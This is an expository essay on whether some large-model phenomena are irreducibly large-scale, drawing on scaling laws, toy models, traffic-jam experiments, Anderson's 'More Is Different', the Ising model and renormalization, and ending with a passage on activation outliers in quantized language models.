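# Whether Some Large-Model Phenomena Are Irreducibly Large-Scale

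## What does it mean to call a phenomenon irreducibly large-scale?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. They start out random, and a training procedure nudges them, over and over, so that the network's outputs move closer to the desired ones. For a language model the training data are text, and the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Larger models and larger datasets both cost more computation, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. The final loss depends on parameters, data and computation in a strikingly regular way: within one family of networks, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe it as a power law in each. A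 fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. In its barest form, for a model with N parameters,

L(N) = A · N^(−α),

where the constants A and α come from measurement. Ten times as many parameters then always multiply the loss by the same factor, 10^(−α). If α were 0.1, that factor would be about 0.79.

Some phenomena first appeared in very large models, including the ability to add three-digit numbers and certain ways in which training breaks down. Whether they occur only in large models is partly a practical question, because a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, is far too expensive for most researchers to train repeatedly as an experiment. They work with substitutes instead. A small model is a network of the same kind with far fewer parameters, trained on similar data. A toy model is a network, task or dataset deliberately stripped down to isolate one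 phenomenon. A solvable model is an idealised system, possibly infinitely large, whose behaviour a theorist can calculate.

Physicists have relied on toy models for a century. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, says they use these models to find out what is possible and which ingredients are enough to produce an effect. His standard example is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and interact with their neighbours. It leaves out most of what a real magnet contains, and physicists introduced it to see whether statistical mechanics could produce a sharp magnetic transition. Deep learning has toy models too. Removing every nonlinear step from a network leaves a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x, and theorists can solve its training exactly under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights. In the solution, the network learns the parts of its task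 one after another, starting with the strongest statistical pattern, and Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary networks often behave in much the same way. They also concede that the toy models which keep the nonlinear steps each capture only a slice of real training, and that no common framework yet connects them.

### Small is not the same as simple

Two contrasts run together in this subject. One is between small and large, the other between simple and complicated.

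A network with infinitely many neurons in each layer can be easier to analyse than a real one, because a theorist can follow the overall distribution of the neurons instead of each one. Simon and colleagues compare this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles and which still works for an ordinary container of gas. A 100-million-parameter model trained on web text is tiny next to a frontier model, but it has absorbed grammar, facts and a good deal of junk from its data, and nobody can calculate what it will do. In physics, too, a larger system can be simpler to describe. Describing a liquid at equilibrium requires its density, its temperature and an equation relating them, and McKenzie observes that this is arguably a lot simpler than the quantum theory of a single proton.

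The confusion matters when an experiment fails. Suppose a behaviour shows up in a frontier model but in no toy model. The toy models may be too small, or their training data may lack something that web text contains. To find out, one has to train a small model on web text. If the behaviour appears there, size was not the obstacle. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a calculation at infinite width may reproduce a behaviour well without giving any reason to expect it at a width of fifty.

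### Five readings of "irreducible"

If emergent properties are defined as those that a system's parts lack, then, as McKenzie remarks, none of them can be reduced to a property of the parts. Shininess in gold is irreducible in this sense. This doesn't help with networks, because the usual comparison is between a small network and a large one, rather than between a network and its parts. For networks, "irreducibly large-scale" can mean at least five things.

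| Reading | The claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Small models trained in the ordinary way do not show the phenomenon | A series of models, alike except for scale, in which only the large ones show it | An ordinarily trained small model that shows it |
| Reproduction | No small system, however designed, shows it | A proof that it needs a minimum size; more weakly, the failure of determined attempts | One small system, however contrived, that shows it |
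| Prediction | Measurements on small models do not forecast it | Good forecasts, fixed before the large model exists, that miss | Forecasts fixed in advance that repeatedly come true |
| Explanation | Only concepts defined for the large system explain it | An account in aggregate terms that succeeds where accounts in terms of parts or small systems fail | A derivation from concepts that already apply to the parts or to small systems |
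| Compression | No description much shorter than the system itself predicts it | A proof to that effect; more weakly, predictors that lose accuracy whenever anyone shortens them | A short description that predicts it accurately enough |

The appearance reading depends heavily on the words "in the ordinary way". Researchers training a 22-billion-parameter image model found that training failed when its attention logits, the scores by which the model weighs parts of its input against each other, grew too large. This was one of several failures that large-scale teams had reported and that did not occur in smaller models with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, then trained small language models while varying the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, over three orders of magnitude.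 At high learning rates, the small models failed too. The remedy from the 22-billion-parameter model also worked on them, which is good evidence that the failure was the same. So the appearance claim held under matched settings, but the claim that small models could not reproduce the failure was false.

A single success refutes the claim that small models can't reproduce a phenomenon, but no number of failures proves it, because someone may later design a small model that does. The claim also has no content unless it states what size counts as "small".

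A claim that a phenomenon can or can't be predicted has to specify the quantity being predicted. The 2025 paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses a 2022 observation by Ganguli and colleagues that performance is predictable in general but can change abruptly and without warning on a specific task. Both can be true of the same model. The prediction also has to come before the large model's result is known, because a curve fitted afterward is not a forecast.

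Explanation is harder to pin down, because people disagree about what counts as one. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reports that theorists have found sudden abilities hard to explain by mathematical analysis of training, and that many instead describe them as basic skills combining into a complex one. A skill belongs to many parameters together rather than to any single one. If only explanations in terms of skills ever work, the explanation reading gains some support, but not much, because small models have skills too. It loses that support if someone derives the skills from the equations of training.

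How far a description of a large model can be compressed depends on what it has to predict. A scaling law with a few constants can predict the loss of a model with billions of parameters. But Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote researchers at Anthropic as saying that, even in fairly simple cases, only an overwhelmingly large causal graph seems to describe faithfully how a model arrived at a given answer. Philosophers have a related idea, weak emergence. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* defends a version called "explanatory incompressibility", in which the small-scale facts explain the large-scale ones, but only in an especially complicated way.

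### Which readings go together

The reproduction reading implies the appearance reading, because if no small system of any design shows a phenomenon, ordinarily trained small models do not show it either. The compression reading implies that the phenomenon cannot be predicted from small models, because a successful forecast would itself be a short description of it.

A phenomenon can be absent from small models and still be predictable from them. For example, a loss may be too low for any small model in a family to reach, but a scaling law fitted to those models may predict the scale at which larger ones will reach it. Wortsman and colleagues made a similar prediction about a training failure. They extrapolated from measurements on smaller models that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and an experiment confirmed it.

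Researchers can also reproduce a phenomenon without understanding it. They can see the loss fall as a power law in experiments that use little compute, but Simon and colleagues say that no one yet knows why it does or why the exponents have the values they do.

Claims about explanation and claims about compression can both suggest that large systems are special, but they are in tension. A large-scale explanation usually takes the form of an effective theory, a set of laws in aggregate variables that predicts without microscopic detail. Such a theory is a short description, so anyone who thinks large models have laws of their own normally expects them to be compressible. Calling the models incompressible means expecting that no such laws will be found, at least for the behaviour in question.

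### A traffic jam under all five readings

A traffic jam that forms on an open road for no visible reason is a good test case because physicists have reproduced one in an experiment. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* (Plus), researchers from several Japanese universities put 22 vehicles on a 230-metre single-lane ring, with the drivers keeping to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave of near-standstill formed and travelled backwards round the ring. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) followed this up in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, using 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium.

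Up to 25 cars flowed freely, and with 28 or more there were jams. The jam would look irreducible in the appearance sense if this series were the only evidence, but the earlier experiment had produced a jam with 22 cars on a shorter ring. Density matters rather than the number of cars, and 22 cars on 230 metres is about 0.096 per metre, while 25 cars on 314 metres is 0.080. The number of cars tracked density within the series only because the ring stayed the same length. The drivers' behaviour also mattered. On the first day they were so cautious that their speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, even with 40 on the ring, and Tadaki and colleagues left all of that day's sessions except the warm-ups out of their main analysis.

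The claim that a small system cannot reproduce the phenomenon fails for motorway jams, unless "small" means one car. A few dozen cars can produce a jam that moves backwards at about 20 km/h, roughly the speed of jams on real expressways.

The evidence on prediction is less clear. On the ring, free traffic moved at about 40 km/h and the threshold lay between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. Expressway traffic at 120 km/h needs three times the headway, so its threshold should be about 0.027 to 0.03 cars per metre. The observed value is about 0.025, which is decent agreement but weaker evidence than a forecast, because the expressway figure was already known. With 28 to 30 cars, the ring also showed both free and jammed flow at the same density, so density does not determine which of the two a driver will meet near the threshold.

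Judged by how they are explained, traffic jams are a mixed case, because the explanation uses both large-scale and small-scale concepts. Density and flow are large-scale, since they describe a stream of traffic and a lone car has neither. But *Self-Organized Criticality and 1/f Noise in Traffic* studies a toy model of cars on a ring and obtains all its critical exponents, the numbers that govern behaviour near the threshold, from the balance between cars entering a jam and cars leaving it. The experiments also did not settle what kind of change jamming is. *Phase Transitions in Traffic Models* treats whether jamming is a genuine phase transition or a smooth crossover as an open question in most such models, and argues that no genuine transition occurs in a broad class of them.

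*Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* gives an example of compression, a model by Mahnke and Pieret that leaves out the cars' positions and tracks only the number of cars in the jam. Cars leave the jam at a constant rate. Mahnke and Kaupužs used this model to derive the probability of each queue length and a switch from free to congested traffic at a critical density. For 40 cars, one number replaces 40 positions and 40 speeds. There may be no comparably short way to predict which driver will brake first.

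### Two uses of "emergence"

In general, emergence is behaviour that a whole has but its parts lack. In the debate about large models, the word has two more specific meanings.

One meaning is that the phenomenon appears suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance typically stays near chance up to some size and then climbs. The standard example is three-digit addition, for which Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. How sudden such jumps are depends partly on how answers are scored.

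In its other use, "emergence" means a new level of description. For Krakauer and colleagues, the minimum sign of emergence is a coarse-graining, which replaces many microscopic variables with a few aggregate ones to give a shorter description that still predicts. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how a fluid flows without tracking each molecule. They say explicitly that emergence need not be abrupt.

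The word's shift from one use to the other can be traced. According to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 2022 paper drew on a blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken inspiration from the physicist P. W. Anderson's 1972 essay on why "more is different". Along the way, the comparison changed from one between parts and wholes in Anderson's essay to one between small and large wholes in the 2022 definition.

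Examples from physics show that neither use implies the other. Water's density jumps when it boils, but McKenzie doesn't count this as qualitative novelty, because liquid can also turn into gas without a jump if pressure and temperature follow a suitable path. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

The two claims also need different evidence. Scores from models of many sizes can show whether an ability appears suddenly, but not whether a network has acquired a new level of description. That requires evidence of coarse-graining inside the network, a point the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) draws from Krakauer and colleagues. Sudden onset matters mainly for how abilities appear and whether they can be predicted, whereas a new level of description matters for explanation and compression. Sudden onset therefore also affects whether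 anyone gets a warning before a dangerous ability arrives. Rescoring a test so that a jagged curve becomes smooth answers the claim about onset but not the claim about levels, which is the one Anderson's argument supports.

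## What does "more is different" claim in physics?

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) objected to a ranking of the sciences. The physicist V. F. Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws. Anderson, who studied solids at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had heard a leader in materials science use this division to argue, at a conference on the field's fundamental problems, that the field had few or none.

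Anderson says that he fully accepts reductionism, and that all ordinary matter obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory. He denies the converse, which he calls the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who has the fundamental laws can reconstruct the universe from them. He arranges the sciences in a rough order, in which the things that chemists study obey the laws of many-body physics and those that cell biologists study obey the laws of molecular biology. At each step, he argues, scientists need new laws and concepts, and finding them takes as much creativity as it did at the step before.

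The argument depends on a difference between obeying a physical law and being determined by it. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, an article on Anderson's essay, illustrates this with amino acids. Their left-handed and right-handed forms are equally likely under physical law, yet the amino acids of living things have a single handedness. This is consistent with physical law but not explained by it alone.

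### From ammonia to sugar

Anderson's main evidence is a series of molecules of increasing size. Chemists describe ammonia as a pyramid with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogens at the base. This arrangement gives the molecule an electric dipole moment, a separation of positive from negative charge. Anderson found this puzzling as a student because his professor was teaching that nothing has a dipole moment. The professor's precise claim was that no stationary state, meaning a state that does not change in time, has a dipole moment. Such a state must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it, and those laws do not distinguish a pyramid from its mirror image.

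Both descriptions are right because the nitrogen atom tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens, inverting the pyramid about 3 × 10^10 times per second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, so their dipole moments cancel.

Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, PH3, weighs twice as much as ammonia, and Anderson puts its inversion rate at a tenth of ammonia's. Phosphorus trifluoride, PF3, has much heavier fluorine atoms in place of the hydrogens, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although theory implied that it eventually would. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and at normal temperatures neither tunnelling nor heat ever inverts it. A chemist can then ignore inversion and treat the molecule's handedness as fixed, a situation in which Anderson says the symmetry laws have been "not repealed, but broken".

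"More Is Different" adds that the symmetry can survive on average across a population of molecules. A chemist who synthesises sugar near thermal equilibrium gets equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules. Only living organisms produce sugar of one handedness, but large crystals can break a symmetry without living things. Many have a dipole moment in every unit cell, the small block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. A crystal with the opposite moment would have the same energy, but the system is so large that nothing would convert one into the other within the age of the universe.

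Inversion gets slower along this series until it no longer matters, with no new force and no size at which the behaviour jumps. The point at which it stops mattering therefore depends on how long the observer is prepared to wait. The useful description also changes along the series, since ammonia's pyramid is a temporary configuration, while a sugar molecule's handedness is as permanent as its other properties.

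Anderson also argues that three, four or ten particles whirling around each other in an atomic nucleus have no definite shape, so they cannot strictly be called a football or a plate. Shape becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles (N → ∞). But physicists can work out the spectrum of a large football-shaped body and then recognise an imperfect version of it in a real nucleus. In his view, a computer given only the fundamental laws could not reach this result, because it would have to solve the problem for infinitely many particles and then apply the solution to a finite nucleus, and he calls both steps impossible.

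Anderson's historical evidence is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold metals. By his account, physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every fundamental law they needed. This is good evidence that having the laws is not the same as understanding what follows from them, but it doesn't show that no derivation exists, since physicists did eventually find an explanation.

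Anderson concludes that synthesis, working up from a system's parts to the whole, is "all but impossible", but that analysis, working down from the whole to the parts, can be very fruitful. He doubts, for example, that Brian Josephson would have discovered the Josephson effect, which involves quantum interference between superconductors, without understanding broken symmetry. He also cautions that complexity in the simplest physical cases may offer no useful parallel to complexity in biology and culture, so applying his argument to trained networks requires separate evidence.

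Readers disagree about how strong a claim this is. Mainwood (2006), in *Is More Different?*, argues against most commentators that Anderson and his followers are making a claim about large-scale properties themselves, and not only about how physicists should do research. Much of Anderson's essay is worded more modestly, describing results that would be "extremely difficult" to derive. A magnet helps show how much of the argument still holds when somebody does carry out the derivation.

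### A magnet worked through

In the Ising model, each arrow, or spin, has the value +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins contribute an energy of −J if they agree and +J if they disagree, where J is positive. At temperature T, an arrangement with energy E occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Neighbouring spins are therefore more likely to agree than disagree, but the difference shrinks as T rises.

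Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, begins with the smallest possible magnet, a single spin in an applied magnetic field. Its average value is

⟨σ⟩ = tanh h,

where h is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs smoothly from −1 to +1. One spin on its own has no transition.

A simple approximation, mean-field theory, extends this result to a large magnet. Suppose that a spin has z neighbours, and replace each neighbour by its average value, m. Together they act on the spin like a field of strength h = zJm/kT. But the spin is no different from its neighbours, so its average must also be m. This gives

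m = tanh(m·Tc/T), with Tc = zJ/k.

m = 0 always satisfies this equation. Above Tc it is the only solution, because tanh x is smaller than x for every positive x. Below Tc there are two more, one positive and one negative, which describe a magnet with most of its spins pointing the same way. The positive solution is about 0.173 at 0.99Tc, 0.525 at 0.9Tc and 0.958 at 0.5Tc. (At 0.9Tc, for example, tanh(0.525/0.9) ≈ tanh 0.583 ≈ 0.525.) As the magnet cools, its magnetisation therefore stays at zero until Tc and then rises steeply. Just below Tc it is approximately √3·(1 − T/Tc)^(1/2). The power 1/2 is a critical exponent, a number that describes how a quantity changes near a transition.

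No finite magnet has a transition this sharp. Physicists obtain the magnetisation and other thermal quantities from the free energy, which is essentially the logarithm of a sum of terms exp(−E/kT), one for each arrangement of the spins. With finitely many spins, the sum has finitely many terms, each positive and smooth in temperature and field, so the sum and its logarithm are smooth too. A kink or a jump can appear only in the limit of infinitely many spins.

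Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged when there is no applied field, so each arrangement is exactly as probable as its opposite. This symmetry makes the long-run average magnetisation of any finite magnet zero at every temperature above absolute zero, just as the dipole moment of ammonia's stationary state is zero. The value 0.958 describes what an observer sees before the magnet reverses.

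The probability rule is also enough to estimate how long the magnet takes to reverse. The calculation is easiest in a version of the model where every spin interacts equally with every other, and the equation for m becomes exact as N grows. There are about e^(0.693N) arrangements with zero magnetisation and only about e^(0.103N) with magnetisation 0.958. But at half the critical temperature, each of the magnetised arrangements is more probable than each unmagnetised one by a factor of about e^(0.917N), because its energy is lower. Multiplying this factor by the number of magnetised arrangements gives e^(1.020N), so the magnetised state is about e^(0.327N) times as probable as the state with zero magnetisation. If spins flip one at a time, the magnet has to pass through zero magnetisation to reverse, so the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to this ratio.

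The ratio is about 26 for 10 spins and about 10^14 for 100. If one attempt takes a picosecond, 100 spins reverse after a few minutes, while 300 spins take around 10^30 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The waiting time grows a little more slowly when spins interact only with their neighbours, because the magnet can then reverse as a wall between up and down regions sweeps across it. The energy of the wall depends on its area, so in three dimensions the logarithm of the waiting time grows as N^(2/3).

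The response to an applied field also becomes sharper as the number of spins grows. At half the critical temperature, a weak field h gives N fully connected spins an average magnetisation of about 0.958·tanh(0.958·N·h), so the spins switch from mostly down to mostly up over a range of h proportional to 1/N. For a thousand spins, a field of about 0.003 produces 99% of the full effect, and for 10^23 spins a field of about 3 × 10^(−23) is enough. Butterfield describes this steepening and quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff's variation on Anderson's title, "more is the same; infinitely more is different". Physicists did not find it obvious that a sharp transition needs an infinite system, and at a 1937 meeting in memory of Van der Waals, Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote.

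Physicists demonstrate that more is different with a toy model of a magnet, taken to the limit of infinitely many spins. The model needs a large number of spins, but it has only one kind of part and one kind of interaction, and it leaves out the chemistry of iron. One of the clearest examples of Anderson's point is therefore a very simple model, which is a problem for anyone who cites him to argue that simple models can't capture large systems.

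### Renormalization and universality

Mean-field theory is crude because it ignores how neighbouring spins fluctuate together. For a chain of spins, where z = 2, it predicts a transition at a temperature of 2J/k, but a chain has no transition at any temperature above zero. Renormalization is a more careful method, and the chain is simple enough to renormalize by hand.

Write K for J/kT, the strength of the coupling relative to the temperature. Pick every second spin in the chain and add up the probabilities over both of its possible values, which removes it from the description. Its two neighbours have now become adjacent. The remaining spins have exactly the same probabilities as before, provided that the coupling between them has a new value K′, given by

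tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The result is another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. Repeating the step from K = 1 gives couplings of about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Viewed from further and further away, the chain looks increasingly like a row of independent spins. This happens for every finite starting value of K, so a chain never becomes a permanent magnet.

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) describes the general procedure. In d dimensions, physicists group the parts into blocks b sites wide, so that N parts become N′ = N/b^d. They then look for an energy function of the same form, with new coupling strengths, that leaves the total free energy unchanged. This usually requires approximations, because in two or more dimensions each step introduces new kinds of coupling.

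In two and three dimensions, the couplings still shrink at each step above the critical temperature, as they do in the chain. Below it they grow, and the system looks more and more ordered. Exactly at the critical temperature, they approach a fixed point, a set of values that the procedure leaves unchanged. A system there looks statistically the same at every magnification.

The behaviour near the fixed point determines the exponents. Consider the correlation length ξ, the typical distance over which spins influence each other, and let δ be the distance from the critical temperature. Each step shortens ξ by a factor of b when measured in blocks, because the blocks are b times wider. It also multiplies δ by some factor λ greater than 1, since a system that is not quite critical moves away from the fixed point. After n steps, δ·λ^n is about 1, and the correlation length is about one block.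 The original correlation length must then have been about b^n, which works out as

ξ ≈ δ^(−ν), with ν = ln b / ln λ.

If b and λ were both 2, for example, halving the distance from the critical temperature would double the correlation length. The material's details help determine the critical temperature, but the exponent depends only on λ, which is a property of the fixed point.

This explains universality. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class and have the same exponents, even if they differ in detail. Norton reports that very few values of the exponents describe very many substances.

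Fluids and magnets are the standard example. The Ising model becomes a model of a fluid if space is divided into cells, with an up spin representing a cell that contains a molecule and a down spin an empty one. Attraction between molecules then corresponds to alignment of spins, and density corresponds to magnetisation. The magnet's critical temperature corresponds to the fluid's critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. A fluid near that point belongs to the same class as a magnet whose spins have two possible directions, so the difference in density between liquid and gas vanishes with the same exponent as the magnetisation.

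The similarity does not extend to the critical temperature, which in the mean-field formula Tc = zJ/k depends on the number of neighbours and the strength of their interaction. A model that predicts the right exponents can therefore still be badly wrong about the temperature at which a particular metal loses its magnetism. Even the exponents can be misleading, because of what Butterfield, following Mainwood, describes as crossover, in which a substance shows the exponents of one class as it approaches its critical point and then switches to those of another as it gets closer.

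Robert Laughlin and David Pines, two physicists who share Anderson's outlook, draw a stronger conclusion from this independence from detail. WordDisk's *A Different Universe*, an encyclopaedia article on Laughlin's book, explains his term "protectorate" as a robust regime of behaviour that does not depend on the physics at smaller scales. Vibrations in a crystal are an example. In a passage that Mainwood quotes, Laughlin and Pines insist that the low-energy excitations of a solid are particles in the same sense as electrons, even though these excitations do not exist outside the solid. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, also claim that the exactness of the quantum Hall effect, in which a material's electrical response takes precisely fixed values, cannot be deduced from microscopic laws and would survive a change in those laws.

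These are two separate claims, and universality supports only one of them. If many different microscopic laws lead to the same large-scale behaviour, then that behaviour would indeed survive a change from one of these laws to another. It does not follow that nobody can deduce the behaviour from any of them. Renormalization starts with the couplings between individual spins and derives the fact that most of their details do not matter. (Some properties of infinite lattices are provably undecidable, but that result rests on a different argument.)

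### When does a false model explain?

The Ising model does not accurately describe any real magnet, yet it helps explain the behavior of magnets and even fluids. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use universality to account for this. They argue that such a model explains because there is an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike and why the details that distinguish them are irrelevant, not because the model shares features with the real system.

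Batterman and Rice's main example is a toy fluid called the lattice gas automaton, in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid and follow simple rules when they meet. No real fluid is like this, but averaging over many particles gives a smooth flow, and in a pipe it has the same parabolic profile as a real fluid in steady, layered flow. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, which defends Batterman and Rice, sets out three questions that they think an explanation of this agreement must answer: why the shared features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features at all. Here, the shared features are local interactions, conservation of quantities such as momentum, and a certain symmetry in the rules. Batterman and Rice use a renormalization argument to show that these features are enough to put the toy and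 the real fluid in the same class.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections. First, if the toy fluid explains the real one because both belong to the same class, then the real fluid should explain the toy equally well, and no scientist thinks it does. Second, belonging to the same class is itself a feature the two fluids share, so the account risks becoming the kind Batterman and Rice reject. Third, Lange sees no reason why an explanation should have to answer all three of their questions. A symmetry can explain a flow even if the explanation doesn't say where the symmetry comes from.

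The defence replies that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern that many different systems share, and neither fluid explains the other. This deals with the asymmetry, but it means the toy model explains nothing by itself. The explanation depends on the argument that the model belongs to the same class as the real system. Without such an argument, as the defence says, the agreement between the two might be a helpful coincidence.

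Other critics doubt that renormalization can explain as much as claimed. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalization cannot answer the three questions, at least not by itself. Mainwood accuses Batterman of conflating several different methods of renormalization. Another difficulty is practical, since showing that a system flows to a particular fixed point requires already knowing something about its interactions.

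Lange's view is less demanding than Batterman and Rice's, since it allows an explanation to rest on shared features whose origin is unknown. But on either view, showing that a toy model explains a real system's behaviour takes evidence about the real system, not just a toy that behaves the same way. For the Ising model, physicists have that evidence in the exponents of real substances and in calculations that show which details don't affect them. The evidence also shows that the model explains the exponents but not the critical temperature of iron.

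### Does the infinite limit do any real work?

The Ising argument also falsely assumes infinitely many spins. Every real magnet has finitely many, but the sharp transition exists only in the infinite case. Norton cites Kadanoff's conclusion that systems with finitely many degrees of freedom have no phase transitions. Some philosophers infer that the large-scale theory depends on something that the theory of atoms cannot supply. Fraser describes Laura Ruetsche's related position that certain mathematical structures found only in the infinite limit need to be taken physically seriously.

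Butterfield rejects the inference by separating emergence from irreducibility. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, and he takes reduction to be deduction with the help of suitable definitions, so the same behaviour can be both emergent and reducible. A physicist who takes the limit of infinitely many spins can deduce a sharp transition from their statistical mechanics, and the transition is new compared with anything in a finite magnet. If the physicist keeps the number of spins finite, the deduction fails and the transition looks irreducible. Butterfield also claims that a weaker version of the behaviour, extremely steep but still smooth, occurs before the limit, and that only this version is physically real.

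He also endorses a proposal of Mainwood's under which finite systems, such as a kettle of water, can have phase transitions. A finite system has one if its free energy has a kink or jump in the infinite limit. One can also require that the system be large enough. This condition is vague, as is the word "boil", but it keeps four spins in a square from counting as a magnet with a phase transition.

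Norton reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing approximation from idealization. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first. Norton uses simple shapes to show that taking a limit can produce an approximation without producing an idealization.

A ball of radius 1 can be stretched into a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule. If the ball is stretched into an ellipsoid instead, it also approaches an infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. That limit is an excellent approximation for a long ellipsoid, while the infinite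 cylinder's ratio of 2 is wrong. If the ball grows in all directions, the ratio approaches zero and there is no limiting shape, because a sphere of infinite radius would have no points on it.

The same problem can arise in infinite physical systems. Norton shows that an infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving with no cause and no source of energy, although no finite row can. He then argues that renormalization never needs an infinite system, because the grouping step N′ = N/b^d and the requirement that the free energy stay the same make sense only for finite numbers. Physicists use the limits of the properties of finite systems and don't need to assume that an infinite magnet exists. He adds that establishing a true discontinuity in a real substance would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

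Norton and Butterfield have the stronger argument, at least for magnets. The reversal times and the 1/N narrowing both come from calculations with finite N, and they account for everything an observer could see. A limit is useful because it discards corrections too small to matter, so its usefulness depends on the size of the system. The corrections are negligible for 10^23 spins but not for ten.

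### Anderson's argument under the five readings

Anderson's argument most directly supports the reading about explanation. Magnetisation, broken symmetry and rigidity are properties of many particles together, and physicists who lacked the right concept took 30 years to explain superconductivity from laws they already had. But the argument supports a moderate version of this reading, in which large systems can require new concepts that can still be deduced from the parts. For example, once physicists have the concept of magnetisation, they can derive its behaviour from individual spins and their couplings.

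In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton complains that the debate over phase transitions confuses two senses of "level". One contrasts molecules with thermodynamic quantities, and the other contrasts few components with many. Anderson's essay uses both senses. He compares small systems with larger ones in the series from ammonia to sugar, and one kind of description with another in his remarks about chemistry and biology. The two contrasts coincide in a magnet, because thermodynamic quantities become well defined only when there are many spins, but they need not coincide elsewhere.

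Anderson's molecules support a graded version of the appearance reading. A small molecule loses its orientation and a large one keeps it, but no particular size separates the two, and whether a given molecule counts as keeping its orientation depends on how long one observes it.

His argument does not address the claim that no small system can reproduce a large-scale phenomenon. By the estimate above, 300 spins at half the critical temperature will hold their direction for longer than the universe has existed. Requiring a perfectly sharp transition would rule out all real magnets, not just small ones.

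It also doesn't settle whether measurements on small systems can forecast what larger ones will do. Anderson says that nobody will understand large aggregates by a "simple extrapolation" from a few particles, but his argument is about deriving behaviour from fundamental laws. Extrapolating from a series of measurements is a different task, and it works in the fully connected magnet, where reversal times for 20, 40 and 60 spins would show the exponential growth and give a fair forecast for 100.

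Anderson does not support the compression reading. His best examples are systems that a short description captures extremely well. A single number, m, summarizes the directions of 10^23 spins, and a few exponents apply to many substances. If some large system had no description much shorter than itself, it would differ from a small one in a way that has no precedent in Anderson's magnets and crystals.

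## Which large-model phenomena have been reproduced in small systems?

Small versions of a large-model phenomenon can vary widely in how well they succeed, because merely resembling the phenomenon does little to explain it. The same is true of minimal models in physics.

The weakest kind of success is showing the same effect in a small system. That is enough to refute the reproduction reading, but the cause may differ. A stronger success is showing the same mechanism. Researchers find what produces the effect in the small system, intervene on that cause in the large model, and see the effect change as expected. The strongest is using the small system to predict something new about large models that later turns out to be true. Each grade is usually harder to reach than the one before, but a fitted curve can sometimes predict well without anyone knowing the mechanism, so a case can reach the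 third grade without reaching the second.

### Activation outliers

The numbers that pass between a network's layers are its activations. At each layer, every token has a list of them, often thousands long, and each place in the list is a feature dimension. Engineers save memory by quantizing these numbers, or rounding them to 8-bit integers. The simplest method finds the largest absolute value, M, and multiplies everything by 127/M before rounding, so neighbouring integers represent values M/127 apart. If M is 3, the gap is about 0.024, and 0.2 becomes 0.19 when converted back. If a single activation reaches 60, the gap widens to 0.47 and 0.2 becomes zero.

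Very large activations seemed to appear suddenly with scale. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) examined models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it held values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit rounding began to fail at about the same size. With the simplest rounding method, a 13-billion-parameter model predicted text worse than a 6.7-billion-parameter one.

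The models' predictions also depended on the outliers. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 of them, all in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with the loss, by 600 to 1,000%. Doing the same to seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16-bit precision and rounding everything else preserved full performance in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

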